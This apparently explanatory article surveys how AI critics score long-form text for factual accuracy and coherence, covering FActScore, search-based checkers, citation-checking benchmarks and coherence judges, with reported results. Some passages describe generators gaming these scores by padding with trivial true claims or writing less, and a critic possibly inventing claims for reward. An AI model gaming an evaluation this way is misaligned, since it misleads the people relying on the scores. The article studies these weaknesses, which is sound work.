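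The last step combines the verdicts:

FActScore = number of supported claims / number of claims.

The Hodgkin biography scores 7/8, or 87.5%. A generator's score is its average over many biographies, leaving out any it declined to write.

The score depends on how the critic splits the text. If it treats the prize and its date as one claim, the biography scores 6/7, or 85.7%. *RLAC* gives a worse example, a sentence about the singer and actor Aaron Kwok that yields seven claims, six of which largely repeat each other ("is a singer", "is a Hong Kong singer", "is a renowned Hong Kong singer" and so on). If he were not a singer, that one error would count several times. The splitting is also inconsistent, and according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two scoring runs on the same texts produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

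The formula also gives every claim equal weight, as does *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method. Niwa and colleagues found that only a quarter of the claims in their benchmark directly answered the user's question. All six models they tested judged these claims less accurately than supplementary ones. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, was right on 67.0% of the direct answers and 77.0% of the supplementary claims.

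### Short texts and missing facts

The share of supported claims does not measure what a text leaves out. A generator could write only "Dorothy Hodgkin was a chemist. She was born in 1910." This would score 100%, more than the longer biography with its one wrong date. Min and colleagues acknowledged this limit, which affected their own comparisons. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, although GPT-4's biographies averaged 61 claims and ChatGPT's averaged 37.

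To reward coverage as well, a measure needs a target. Suppose a good biography of this length should contain K supported claims, and a text has n claims, of which S are supported. Then

P = S/n, R = min(S/K, 1), and F1@K = 2PR / (P + R).

P is the share of claims that are supported, as before, and R is the share of the target that the text reaches. The table uses a target of eight claims.

| Text | Supported claims | P | R | F1@8 |
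|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cautious sentences | 2 of 2 | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Original biography | 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Original with eight trivial truths added | 15 of 16 | 93.8% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Corrected biography | 8 of 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The cautious text now scores lowest, but the third row shows that a generator can still raise its score by padding. Counting claims also doesn't measure whether they are the important ones. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that gets its facts right but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A critic would need a list of points the biography should cover to notice this omission.

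### Agreement with a source and truth

FActScore measures whether a chosen source supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues chose this measure because sources disagree and users differ in which they trust. A critic can therefore pass a false claim because the source is wrong. In one case, PerplexityAI repeated a Wikipedia statement that a film had won its producer several awards for a debut director, but a table in Wikipedia listed only one.

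A critic scoring a summary of a supplied document should judge whether the summary agrees with the document, so a faithful summary of a mistaken article should pass. For a biography written from memory, the score can change greatly depending on which source the critic checks it against. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* rechecked the claims in biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article. The share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the methods that wrote long texts, and the ranking of the methods changed.

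Whether an answer is correct can also depend on the date. The answers to 46% of the questions in Niwa and colleagues' benchmark can change over time, so each label applies to a recorded date.

### Critics that look things up

A critic without access to a source has to rely on what it learned in training, and it may have the same gaps in knowledge as the generator. Min and colleagues tested ChatGPT as a critic with and without access to a source, on biographies written by ChatGPT itself and by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model.

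| Share of claims judged to be supported | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% |
| ChatGPT from memory | 82.1% | 90.1% |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 47.6% | 65.1% |

When ChatGPT checked factual accuracy from memory, it approved far too much of its own output and that of a related model. With access to Wikipedia, it came much closer to approving the right amount, though it was still lenient.

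A critic can closely estimate the overall share of accurate claims while misjudging individual ones. If it wrongly passes ten claims and wrongly fails ten others, the errors cancel out and its estimate is exactly right. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a method based on the smaller model LLaMA, but that the LLaMA method often estimated the overall score better because its errors were more balanced. An accurate overall score may be enough for comparing generators, but finding the wrong date in one biography requires accurate individual verdicts.

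Niwa and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and with varying amounts of help. They measured performance by macro F1, which here is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. A perfect critic would score 1.

| Critic | From memory | With the deciding passage | With extracts from up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.705 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.549 | 0.770 | 0.700 |
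| Llama-3.1-Swallow (a small Japanese model) | 0.444 | 0.691 | 0.458 |

The small model was nearly as good as the others when it was given the right passage. When it had to find the passage among several pages, it did hardly better than when it relied on memory.

Reading the rest of the answer can make a critic more lenient. Niwa and colleagues showed another small model, LLM-jp-4, the user's question and the generator's full answer along with the deciding passage. The share of claims it called supported rose from 54% to 93%, even though they had told it to use the answer only to work out what the claim referred to. The two commercial models were much less affected. This is a good reason, at least for weaker critics, to make each claim understandable alone and leave out the rest of the answer.

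SAFE (2024) checks claims using web search instead of Wikipedia. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps for a single claim. A model rewrites the claim so that it stands alone, checks that it is relevant, writes up to five search queries, runs each on Google and gives a verdict. This can take 13 calls to a model or search engine per claim, and SAFE starts again for the next claim even if both are about the same event.

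EAVer is a separately trained critic that avoids much of this repetition. It groups claims about the same person or event, judges a group directly if it is confident about every claim, and otherwise searches and keeps short notes to reuse. It learned this from 1,447 example reviews that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with access to the correct labels. The table compares EAVer with other critics on FaStFact-Bench, a set of texts with human labels. The second column gives the over-acceptance rate for single claims. The macro F1 here covers only two labels, supported and unsupported.

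| Critic | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro F1 | Searches per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, from memory | 89.7% | 54.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, from memory | 61.5% | 70.7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, from memory | 42.1% | 72.2 | 0 |
| SAFE, with GPT-4.1 | 65.6% | 62.1 | 106.9 |
| FActScore, with GPT-4.1 | 47.4% | 64.6 | 35.9 |
| EAVer, trained from Qwen3-8B | 35.9% | 74.1 | 3.1 |

Before training, Qwen3-8B accepted nearly every claim. After training, and with a few searches, it was a slightly better critic than its much larger teacher was without search, though it still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Search alone didn't always help. GPT-4.1 accepted slightly more unsupported claims within SAFE, which uses search, than it did without search.

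The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older systems. The test paired each system's claims with the human annotators' claims by similarity of wording, and scored only the verdicts on matched claims. SAFE and FActScore split texts differently from the annotators, so fewer of their claims matched.

A critic that searches only when its confidence is low also needs that confidence to be reliable. On another test set, EAVer was right on 85.1% of the claims it had marked as high confidence, 80.4% of the low-confidence claims and only 67.3% of the medium-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims are deceptively familiar. Einstein, for example, received the 1921 Nobel Prize in 1922, so a page that mentions both years is easy to misread. The error in Hodgkin's biography is similar.

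### Small trained checkers

If the evidence is already available, a much smaller critic can check the output against it. *MiniCheck* (2024) trained one with 770 million parameters that matched GPT-4's accuracy at about 1/400 of the cost. The critic reads a document and a sentence and returns a score for whether the document supports the sentence, which doesn't have to be split into separate claims first.

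The researchers put most of their work into the training examples. GPT-3.5 split a sentence written by a person into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two statements that support it only when combined. For the fact that Hodgkin won her prize in 1964, the statements might be that she was born in 1910 and that she won it in the year she turned 54. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing both statements, which supports the fact, and another that leaves one out and so doesn't support it. Because the two documents look alike, the critic has to combine the statements and can't succeed by matching words. In a related procedure, the researchers started from real documents and removed one sentence at a time. The two procedures produced about 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from an existing dataset.

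The same paper introduced LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled claims and documents that has since become a standard test. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a critic accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. A critic that accepts everything scores 50%. Progress on this test has been slow:

- GPT-4 scores 75.3% and a later MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters 77.4%, according to *ThinknCheck* (2026).
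- ThinknCheck itself, which has only 1 billion parameters but writes out its reasoning before each verdict, scores 78.1%. Without the reasoning, it scores 57.5%.
- The best single model on the public leaderboard in mid-November 2026, nimble-v4-max, scores 79.5%.

A reasoning model doesn't necessarily beat a small trained checker on this material. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), MiniCheck scored higher than OpenAI's o3-mini on five of the eleven datasets, lower on five and the same on one. But a trained checker may not work as well on new subjects. On SciFact, a test with scientific claims, the larger MiniCheck model scored 50.0%, no better than accepting every claim, and ThinknCheck scored 64.7%.

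A panel of models from different companies has done no better than the best single model. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their own company's system. It asks models from three providers questions about each claim and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. The system scored 79.5%, level with nimble-v4-max. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it scored 80.0% and the strictest of its three models alone scored 79.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The panel wrongly rejected fewer supported claims than that model did but also caught fewer unsupported ones. The other two models each caught only about 67% of the unsupported claims.

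Progress may be slow partly because people don't agree on the right answers. In Min and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators checking biographies against Wikipedia gave the same label to 88% to 96% of claims. Claims in news are harder to agree on. *NewsBench* (2026) found a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.39 among experts judging claims in AI-written news reports, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance. The experts mostly disagreed about how strict to be, rather than about the facts. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" requires. An AI judge reached a macro F1 of 0.69 against the experts' final labels.

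### A critic that picks one claim

Checking every claim takes a lot of computation during training, when a generator may write thousands of texts. *RLAC*, first posted in November 2025, reports that a four-sentence biography contains about 17 claims on average and an eight-sentence one about 30. Its critic names only the claim most likely to be false, and an outside checker tests that one.

The outside checker first confirms that the named sentence contains the claim, so that the critic can't earn a reward by inventing one. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia with FActScore's method. The critic earns 1 if the claim is false and 0 if it is true, and the generator earns the opposite. In the Hodgkin biography, a critic that names the incorrect 1969 date for her prize earns 1. If it names her birth in Cairo instead, the generator earns 1 even though the wrong date is still in the text.

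These rewards set a stricter goal than the share of supported claims. Write R(c) = 1 if claim c is true and 0 if it is false. A text is entirely correct only if its worst claim is true, that is, if the minimum of R(c) over all its claims is 1. The critic tries to find that worst claim, and the generator tries to write a text that survives the choice:

max over generators, min over critics, of the average R(c).

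The Hodgkin biography has a share of 87.5% but a minimum of 0. With a perfect critic, one false claim would reduce the generator's reward to 0.

In the experiments, the generator and critic started from the same Qwen3 model but were trained separately. The generator wrote ten biographies per person, and the critic named four suspicious claims in each. The critic worked from memory, and only the outside checker consulted Wikipedia. Both models were trained by direct preference optimisation. The generator learned from pairs of biographies in which one passed and the other failed, and the critic learned from pairs of objections in which one succeeded and the other did not. The table compares the FActScores of RLAC and FactTune-FS, a method that checks every claim, on biographies of 50 people who were not in the training data.

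| Generator and length | Before training | FactTune-FS | RLAC | Checks, FactTune-FS | Checks, RLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, four sentences | 0.610 | 0.754 | 0.776 | 214,911 | 57,600 |
| Qwen3-4B, eight sentences | 0.619 | 0.775 | 0.817 | 341,657 | 48,000 |
| Qwen3-8B, four sentences | 0.696 | 0.786 | 0.796 | 168,735 | 38,400 |
| Qwen3-8B, eight sentences | 0.653 | 0.867 | 0.889 | 438,949 | 76,800 |

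RLAC needed between 3.7 and 7.1 times fewer checks, a much clearer advantage than its improvement in accuracy. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B three times on eight-sentence biographies, each method's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a lead of 0.010 or 0.022 could be chance. FActScore also supplied both the training signal and the final score, so some of the gain over the untrained models may come from learning to score well on FActScore.

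The critic has to keep learning for this to work. At first, it objected to a biography's statement that the theologian Amina Wadud is a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it objected instead to the biography's statement that a Friday prayer she led took place in a mosque, and correctly explained that the prayer was held in a church hall.

A generator trained against a fixed critic had a slightly higher FActScore than one trained against a critic that kept learning (0.825 compared with 0.817), but only because it wrote less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct claims on average, compared with 21.6 with the learning critic and 19.6 before any training. F1@25, which sets a target of 25 claims, is about 0.76 for the fixed critic and 0.84 for the learning one when calculated from these averages.

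Late in training, about 81% of the claims that the fixed critic objected to were true. Since about 18% of the generator's claims were false, the fixed critic did little better than picking claims at random. Around 60% of the learning critic's objections were also mistaken. These mistakes are acceptable in training, where the outside checker catches them, but a person would have to sort through them by hand.

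### When most citations are real

When faults are rarer, a larger share of a critic's flags are false alarms. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows how severe this problem can be for invented citations. The company GPTZero found such citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

HALLMARK contains 2,526 bibliography entries. Some are real, and the others contain faults of 14 kinds, from an invented paper to a real one with its authors swapped. In the main test, twelve general-purpose models from seven developers, none specially trained as a critic, judged entries from memory. Models built some of the false entries and the researchers made or collected the rest, so the results apply to models checking citations they didn't write.

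Let π be the share of citations that are invented, d the critic's catch rate and r its over-rejection rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged citation is invented is the probability that a citation is both invented and flagged, divided by the probability that it is flagged at all:

flag precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)r).

Suppose 2% of citations are invented, or 20 in a set of 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 catches 91.6% of the invented ones, or about 18. It also flags 16.1% of the 980 real ones, or about 158. Only about 18 of its 176 flags are correct, roughly one in ten. The table gives the same calculation for other models.

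| Critic | Invented citations flagged, of 20 | Real citations flagged, of 980 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 1 in 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 151 | 1 in 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 158 | 1 in 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 | 1 in 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18 | 611 | 1 in 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 1 in 39 |

Four of these critics catch about the same number of invented citations, but DeepSeek-V3.2 raises about four times as many flags for a person to check as the Claude models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags are the most precise, but it misses half of the invented citations.

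These models look much better on the benchmark itself, where more than half of the entries are false and 87% of Sonnet's flags are right. Sonnet's catch rate and over-rejection rate are the same in both cases, and only the share of false entries differs. When 2% of citations are invented, even a critic that catches all of them can reject no more than about 2% of the real ones if half of its flags are to be right. No model in the main test had an over-rejection rate close to that low.

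Sonnet's approvals, however, are very reliable. It passes about 824 of the 1,000 citations, and fewer than two of those are invented. A person could concentrate on the 176 it flags, as long as nobody treats a flag as proof of misconduct.

The 2% figure is an estimate, because published audits mostly count affected papers rather than citations. A different rate would change every critic's precision but not their ranking, which depends only on d/r. The same calculation applies to any review of mostly correct text, including the citation checks in Microsoft's Researcher. Two of the models in GauntletScore caught 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 11% of supported ones. If 5% of the claims were unsupported, about a quarter of the flags from a critic with those rates would be correct.

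The error rates also vary with the instructions and over time. In a smaller test, rewording the instructions changed a model's over-rejection rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. With the same instructions, Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September. The ranking does depend on what counts as invented. If a real paper cited with the wrong conference counts as inaccurate rather than invented, some justified flags become false alarms and a different critic ranks first.

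### Failed look-ups and recent papers

In HALLMARK, giving a critic access to databases often increased false alarms, although it should reduce them. When GPT-5.1 could search three databases of papers, its catch rate rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, but its over-rejection rate also rose, from 41.1% to 47.8%. If 2% of citations were invented, about one in 25 of its flags would be correct, with or without the search. Sonnet 4.6's over-rejection rate more than tripled, from 12.7% to 43.1%, when it could call a citation-checking program.

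Kim and colleagues trace this to how the models interpreted a failed search. No database lists every paper, so a real paper is often missing from at least one. The models tended to flag a citation as soon as one search found nothing. To test this explanation, the researchers ran the same searches with a simple program instead of a model and changed only the rule for flagging.

| Rule for flagging a citation | False entries caught | Real entries flagged |
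|---|---|---|
| Any of the three databases lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Most of the databases lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| All three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The strictest rule removes most of the false alarms but misses many faults, because a real paper cited with the wrong authors still appears in the databases. A critic also has to compare the citation's details with the record. The researchers' own program, bibtex-updater, flags a citation if it is missing from the databases or if the record found there contradicts it. The program catches 82.0% of the false entries and flags 5.1% of the real ones. When it passed only the uncertain cases to Sonnet 4.6, the combination caught 99.0% and flagged 3.7%. If 2% of citations were false, about one in three of the combination's flags would be correct. The researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark, so it would probably do less well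 on other data.

A database search can also fail. During the tests, another database, Semantic Scholar, refused every request made with the researchers' access key. A critic that reads such an error as "no record found" accuses an author because of a technical fault. It needs a separate result for failed searches, much like the undecided verdict in claim-by-claim checking.

A critic that judges from memory can also raise false alarms about papers newer than its training data, because many models treat an unfamiliar paper as an invented one. GPT-5.1 wrongly rejected 75.9% of 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41.1% of the real papers in the main test, which were mostly older. Across GPT-5.1 and seven other models, the rate on the newer papers ranged from 59.5% to 88.7%.

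Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 flagged only 12.0% and 7.3% of the recent papers, about the same as their rates on the older papers in the May tests. These two models had some of the most recent training data, so they may have recognised the papers rather than judged unfamiliar ones more carefully. Reminding a model of when its training data ended reduced the false alarms, but mostly because the model then declined to give a verdict. Looking up a recent paper doesn't always help, since databases also take time to add new ones.

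## How does a critic score coherence?

A report can get every fact right and still be hard to follow. In a coherent text, each sentence follows from the last, the parts all serve one line of thought, and nothing contradicts an earlier passage. A text can fail in any one of these respects without failing in the others. The facts in these invented passages are all correct:

| What goes wrong | Passage |
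|---|---|
| Sentences don't follow from each other | Hodgkin received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1964. Cairo is the capital of Egypt. However, penicillin is an antibiotic. She was born there in 1910. |
| The parts don't serve one line of thought | Hodgkin worked out the structure of penicillin. Penicillin comes from a mould. Moulds are fungi, and so are mushrooms. Many mushrooms grow best in damp woods. |
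| One passage contradicts another | Nothing in Hodgkin's career surpassed her work on vitamin B12. She received the Nobel Prize in 1964. Five years later, her group solved the structure of insulin, her greatest achievement. |

In the first passage, "however" introduces no contrast, and "there" refers to a city mentioned two sentences earlier. In the second, each sentence reuses a word from the one before, but the passage doesn't mention Hodgkin after the first sentence. The third has the right dates and discoveries but contains two conflicting opinions, and a critic that checks each claim separately would skip both because they are opinions.

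Two true statements can't contradict each other, so a contradiction in a factual report usually means that one of the statements is false. A story has no outside record to check against, which makes fiction a convenient place to study contradictions separately from factual errors. Research on summaries also uses "consistency" to mean agreement with the source document, which is a matter of factual accuracy.

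### Telling original text from disturbed text

One way to train a coherence critic is to disturb a well-written text and teach a classifier to score the original higher than the disturbed version. Nobody has to mark any faults, because the trainer already knows which version is the original.

In *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018) trained four small classifiers, called discriminators, to guide a neural text generator that continued passages from novels and hotel reviews. Each discriminator judged a different aspect of good writing. The discriminators were separately trained networks, but they scored continuations while the generator was still writing them, rather than reviewing a finished draft.

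The relevance discriminator learned from ten-sentence passages. The first five sentences served as the context and the other five as the true continuation. The false continuation came from a random place elsewhere in the collection. Training maximised

log σ(s_true − s_random),

where s is the discriminator's score and σ converts the difference into a probability. If the true continuation scores 2.0 and the random one 0.5, the discriminator gives the true one an 82% chance of being the better match. Training pushes that figure towards 100%.

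Two other discriminators, for repetition and word choice, learned to tell human continuations from the generator's. The fourth, meant to prevent contradictions, learned from more than 940,000 labelled sentence pairs to classify whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. It compared each new sentence with every earlier one.

People preferred the guided continuations of novels in 47% of comparisons and the unguided ones in 32%. The discriminators therefore helped the generator, but the comparisons didn't measure how closely each discriminator's scores matched human ratings. The generator was far weaker than today's models, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

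A discriminator learns only what it needs to tell real text from its disturbed examples. A random passage from another novel usually has different characters and a different setting, so the relevance discriminator could often succeed by comparing subject matter. It also kept only the strongest signals from each passage, regardless of where they occurred, so shuffling the sentences of the true continuation would probably have barely changed its score.

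### Ratings from a prompted model

A general-purpose model can score coherence without special training if its instructions explain what to look for. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate the coherence of news summaries from 1 to 5. Under their definition, a summary "should build from sentence to sentence to a coherent body of information", which covers flow and a single line of thought but doesn't mention contradictions. The model first turned this definition into a list of evaluation steps, which became part of its instructions for every summary.

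Models tend to give whole-number ratings and to favour one number, such as 3, so many texts end up tied. G-Eval therefore averages the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability that the model assigns to it:

score = Σ p(s) × s.

Suppose the model assigns these probabilities to its ratings of two summaries:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 3.20 |
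| Summary B | 0 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.75 |

The most likely rating for both summaries is 3, but A has the higher weighted score. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked it for each rating 20 times and used the proportion of answers that gave each score. Summary A's probabilities would correspond to two 2s, twelve 3s and six 4s.

G-Eval's coherence scores had a rank correlation of 0.582 with human ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the summaries. Without the weighting, the correlation was 0.560. UniEval, a much smaller model trained as an evaluator, reached 0.575, so special training nearly made up for the difference in size. The summaries were older than GPT-4, so it was not scoring its own output.

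In another test, GPT-4 compared summaries by GPT-3.5, a model from its own family, with summaries by freelance writers. It gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher scores on average, even when people had preferred the writers'. But people barely agreed with each other about these summaries (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), so their preferences are a weak standard for judging GPT-4's.

### Critics trained on scored examples

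A developer can also train a model on texts with scores and written reasons, so that it produces both for new texts. Prometheus is an open critic of this kind. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes it as trained on user-supplied rubrics. WritingBench, the benchmark on which TAISCORE improved a generator's writing, also has a fine-tuned critic, which scores each text against criteria written for that request.

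*Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced Auto-J, a critic based on Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B-chat and trained on GPT-4's judgments of answers to users' requests. To guide GPT-4, the developers wrote 332 criteria for 58 kinds of task, including criteria for structure. They discarded comparisons in which GPT-4 disagreed with existing human labels. They also removed the criteria from Auto-J's own input, because early versions given the criteria often just paraphrased them.

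In the test, each model had to say which of two answers people had preferred, or whether they had rated them equal. Training raised Auto-J's agreement with people from 29.0% to 54.8%, while GPT-4 reached 61.9%. On creative writing, Auto-J reached 54.6% and GPT-4 66.7%. These figures measure overall preference, which depends only partly on coherence, and all the models are now old. A critic trained on another model's judgments also picks up that model's preferences, so it may offer little independence when the same model or a closely related one generates the text.

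### Counting errors by type

Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BOOOOKSCORE*, counted specific errors in book summaries, since a writer can't tell what to repair from a score of 3.2 alone. They bought 100 recent books and had GPT-4 summarise each in two ways. In "updating", GPT-4 revised one running summary as it worked through the book. In "merging", it summarised each part separately and then combined the results. Four experienced proofreaders highlighted every passage that confused them and wrote a question about each. The researchers sorted the 1,193 highlighted passages into eight types.

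| Error | What is wrong | Per 100 sentences, updating | Per 100 sentences, merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, place or object appears without explanation | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Event omission | Key details of an event are missing | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Discontinuity | The time or point of view jumps | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Duplication | The summary repeats itself | 2.1 | 1.2 |
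| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the main plot | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Inconsistency | Two statements conflict | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language | The grammar or wording is unclear | 0.8 | 0.7 |

In one inconsistency, the main character conducts the wedding of his brother Malcolm to Cynthia. The proofreader knew from elsewhere in the summary that Cynthia was the brothers' mother, and asked how a mother and son could marry.

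To automate the count, GPT-4 reads the whole summary and then considers one sentence at a time. It either reports no confusion or writes a question and names the type of error. The score is

BooookScore = sentences without an error / all sentences.

A summary with errors in 3 of its 20 sentences scores 85%, even if one of the three contains two errors. Judging one sentence at a time takes many calls to the model, but GPT-4 generated too many trivial questions when it processed a whole summary at once.

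The proofreaders then checked annotations on summaries they hadn't marked themselves. They agreed that a passage was confusing 78.2% of the time when GPT-4 had flagged it and 79.7% of the time when a colleague had. GPT-4's flags were therefore about as precise as a person's, although it was reviewing its own summaries. Chang and colleagues didn't measure the catch rate, because that would have required several people to read each summary.

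GPT-4's annotations gave almost the same overall scores as the proofreaders': 82.4% against 82.1% for updating, and 90.8% against 89.4% for merging. But GPT-4 flagged more omissions than people did and fewer repetitions and language errors. These opposite errors offset each other in the overall scores, as can also happen with factual accuracy.

Coherence was also a poor predictor of which summary people preferred. They chose the more coherent merged summaries over the updated ones by only 54% to 44%, partly because the updated ones were more detailed.

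### Contradictions far apart in a text

Most early tests of model judges used short texts, typically averaging under 500 tokens, according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), whose own test outputs average more than 9,000. Length matters most when checking for contradictions, because any two sentences might conflict. A text of 40 sentences has 780 pairs, and a novel of 4,000 sentences has about eight million.

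*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) tested whether models could find one contradiction planted in an old fairy tale or other short story. To create the contradiction, a model picked a fact from the story's first act and rewrote the story as if that fact were false. The researchers then joined the original first act to the rewritten later acts. They kept a story only if most of its human checkers confirmed the contradiction, and mixed the kept stories with untouched ones. The table shows how often each reviewer correctly said whether a story contained a contradiction.

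| Reviewer | Stories averaging 731 words | Stories averaging 2,703 words |
|---|---|---|
| English undergraduates | 76% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 70% | 61% |
| Program comparing every pair of sentences | 53% | 48% |

On the longer stories, o1 scored 0.53 when it also had to locate the contradiction, barely more than the 0.51 it would have scored by always answering "no contradiction." All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do much better.

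Comparing isolated pairs of sentences fails because sentences that seem to conflict are often consistent in context. A character may lie, bluff or change, which the program can't detect from two sentences alone. Holtzman and colleagues' contradiction discriminator worked in much the same way and was the weakest of their four discriminators. The language models made subtler mistakes of this kind. In one story, a character said he would not try any suit more than once, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged a contradiction when he tried several different suits.

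Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, built a checker that uses OpenAI's o4-mini to look for one category of problem at a time, such as the timeline or the characters. The model first extracts passages that might conflict, then compares them in pairs and quotes both sides of each contradiction it reports. To test the checker, a Qwen model inserted 1,000 contradictions into 200 stories. The checker caught 55.0% of them, and 88.4% of its flags were correct.

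Two professional web novelists caught only 17.1% of the same contradictions, but they earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 stories within two days, so their result isn't a fair measure of what careful readers can do.

The checker also measured how far each contradiction was from the fact it contradicted. In stories by various models, geographical errors were an average of 31.0% of the story's length away from the original fact, or about 3,100 words in a 10,000-word story. Confusions of perspective were only 4.7% away on average. These figures cover only the contradictions the checker found, so the true averages may be greater if it tends to miss contradictions that are far from the original fact.

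A judge's count of contradictions becomes misleading at the length of a novel. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, asked a judge to read whole stories and report every contradiction. The number reported per 10,000 words fell by about 40% when the stories grew from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and by about 40% again at 100,000. A story five times as long therefore had about 1.8 times as many reported contradictions. Wan and Chen attribute the drop to the judge's inability to list every contradiction in such a long text, rather than to better writing.

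The judge is now asked to report only contradictions that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words, but it must still check those words against everything before them. This depends on the judge keeping track of details from much earlier in the text.

Error counts from different studies aren't comparable. Li, Guo and colleagues reported 0.54 errors per 10,000 words for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, while Wan and Chen, using a version of the same measure, reported 6.2 for the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A newer model is unlikely to contradict itself eleven times as often, so most of the difference probably comes from the judges and the story prompts.

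### Do coherence scores reward fluency and length?

The main objection to all these critics is that they may reward smooth or long writing instead of coherence. A related problem is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the score for another. Psychologists described it in human raters a century ago.

In a study by Holtzman and colleagues, people compared hotel reviews with unguided text and rated them for contradiction on a scale from −2 to 2. The discriminator designed to prevent contradictions improved this rating by 0.02, while the one designed to prevent repetition improved it by 0.30. Less repetitive text may have contained fewer contradictions, but people may also have rated it more favorably because it read better. For novels, raters preferred the machine's continuation to the novelist's by 53% to 29%. The novelists' continuations often referred back to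 earlier parts of the book, and the researchers found it hard to get raters to spend much time on each text.

Halo effects in human ratings also affect critics, because critics are tested against those ratings. In September and October 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch compared judge models with people, using rubrics that rate each quality of a text separately. The four judges in the table come from different developers, and none had special training on these rubrics. The figures are weighted versions of Cohen's kappa, averaged over the qualities in each rubric.

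| Texts | Judges with each other | Judges with human ratings | One person with the other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by language learners | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Replies in casual conversation | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The model judges agreed with each other more than with people, though on essays agreement was highest among the people. On the other texts, the judges matched the human ratings about as well as one person matched the rest. The judges differed from people partly because they were stricter, giving lower ratings on most kinds of text. Noise in the human ratings could also cause such a difference.

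The long answers support the objection more directly. Some were written by ChatGPT and others by Reddit users. A program given only the source of each answer predicted the human rating exactly in 68.1% of cases, and no judge did significantly better. ChatGPT's answers may have been better, but a critic could match the human ratings this often just by recognising ChatGPT's style.

Length can raise a score even when the critic judges each sentence correctly. GPT-4's book summaries often included sentences about characters' resilience and "the complexities of life, love, and identity". Such sentences contain almost no information, so they are unlikely to confuse anyone. If a generator adds five of them to the 20-sentence summary with three faulty sentences, its BooookScore rises from 85% to 88%, unless the critic marks them as irrelevant. With whole novels, length also raises scores because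 the judge misses a larger share of the contradictions.

Planted contradictions help separate coherence from qualities such as fluency and length. Sclar and colleagues' altered stories were nearly as fluent as the originals and about as long, so a critic that rewarded only fluency or length would have scored close to 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76% on short stories, so it must have detected something else, though this may have included traces of style left by the model that rewrote the passages. The results on longer stories are much less reassuring.

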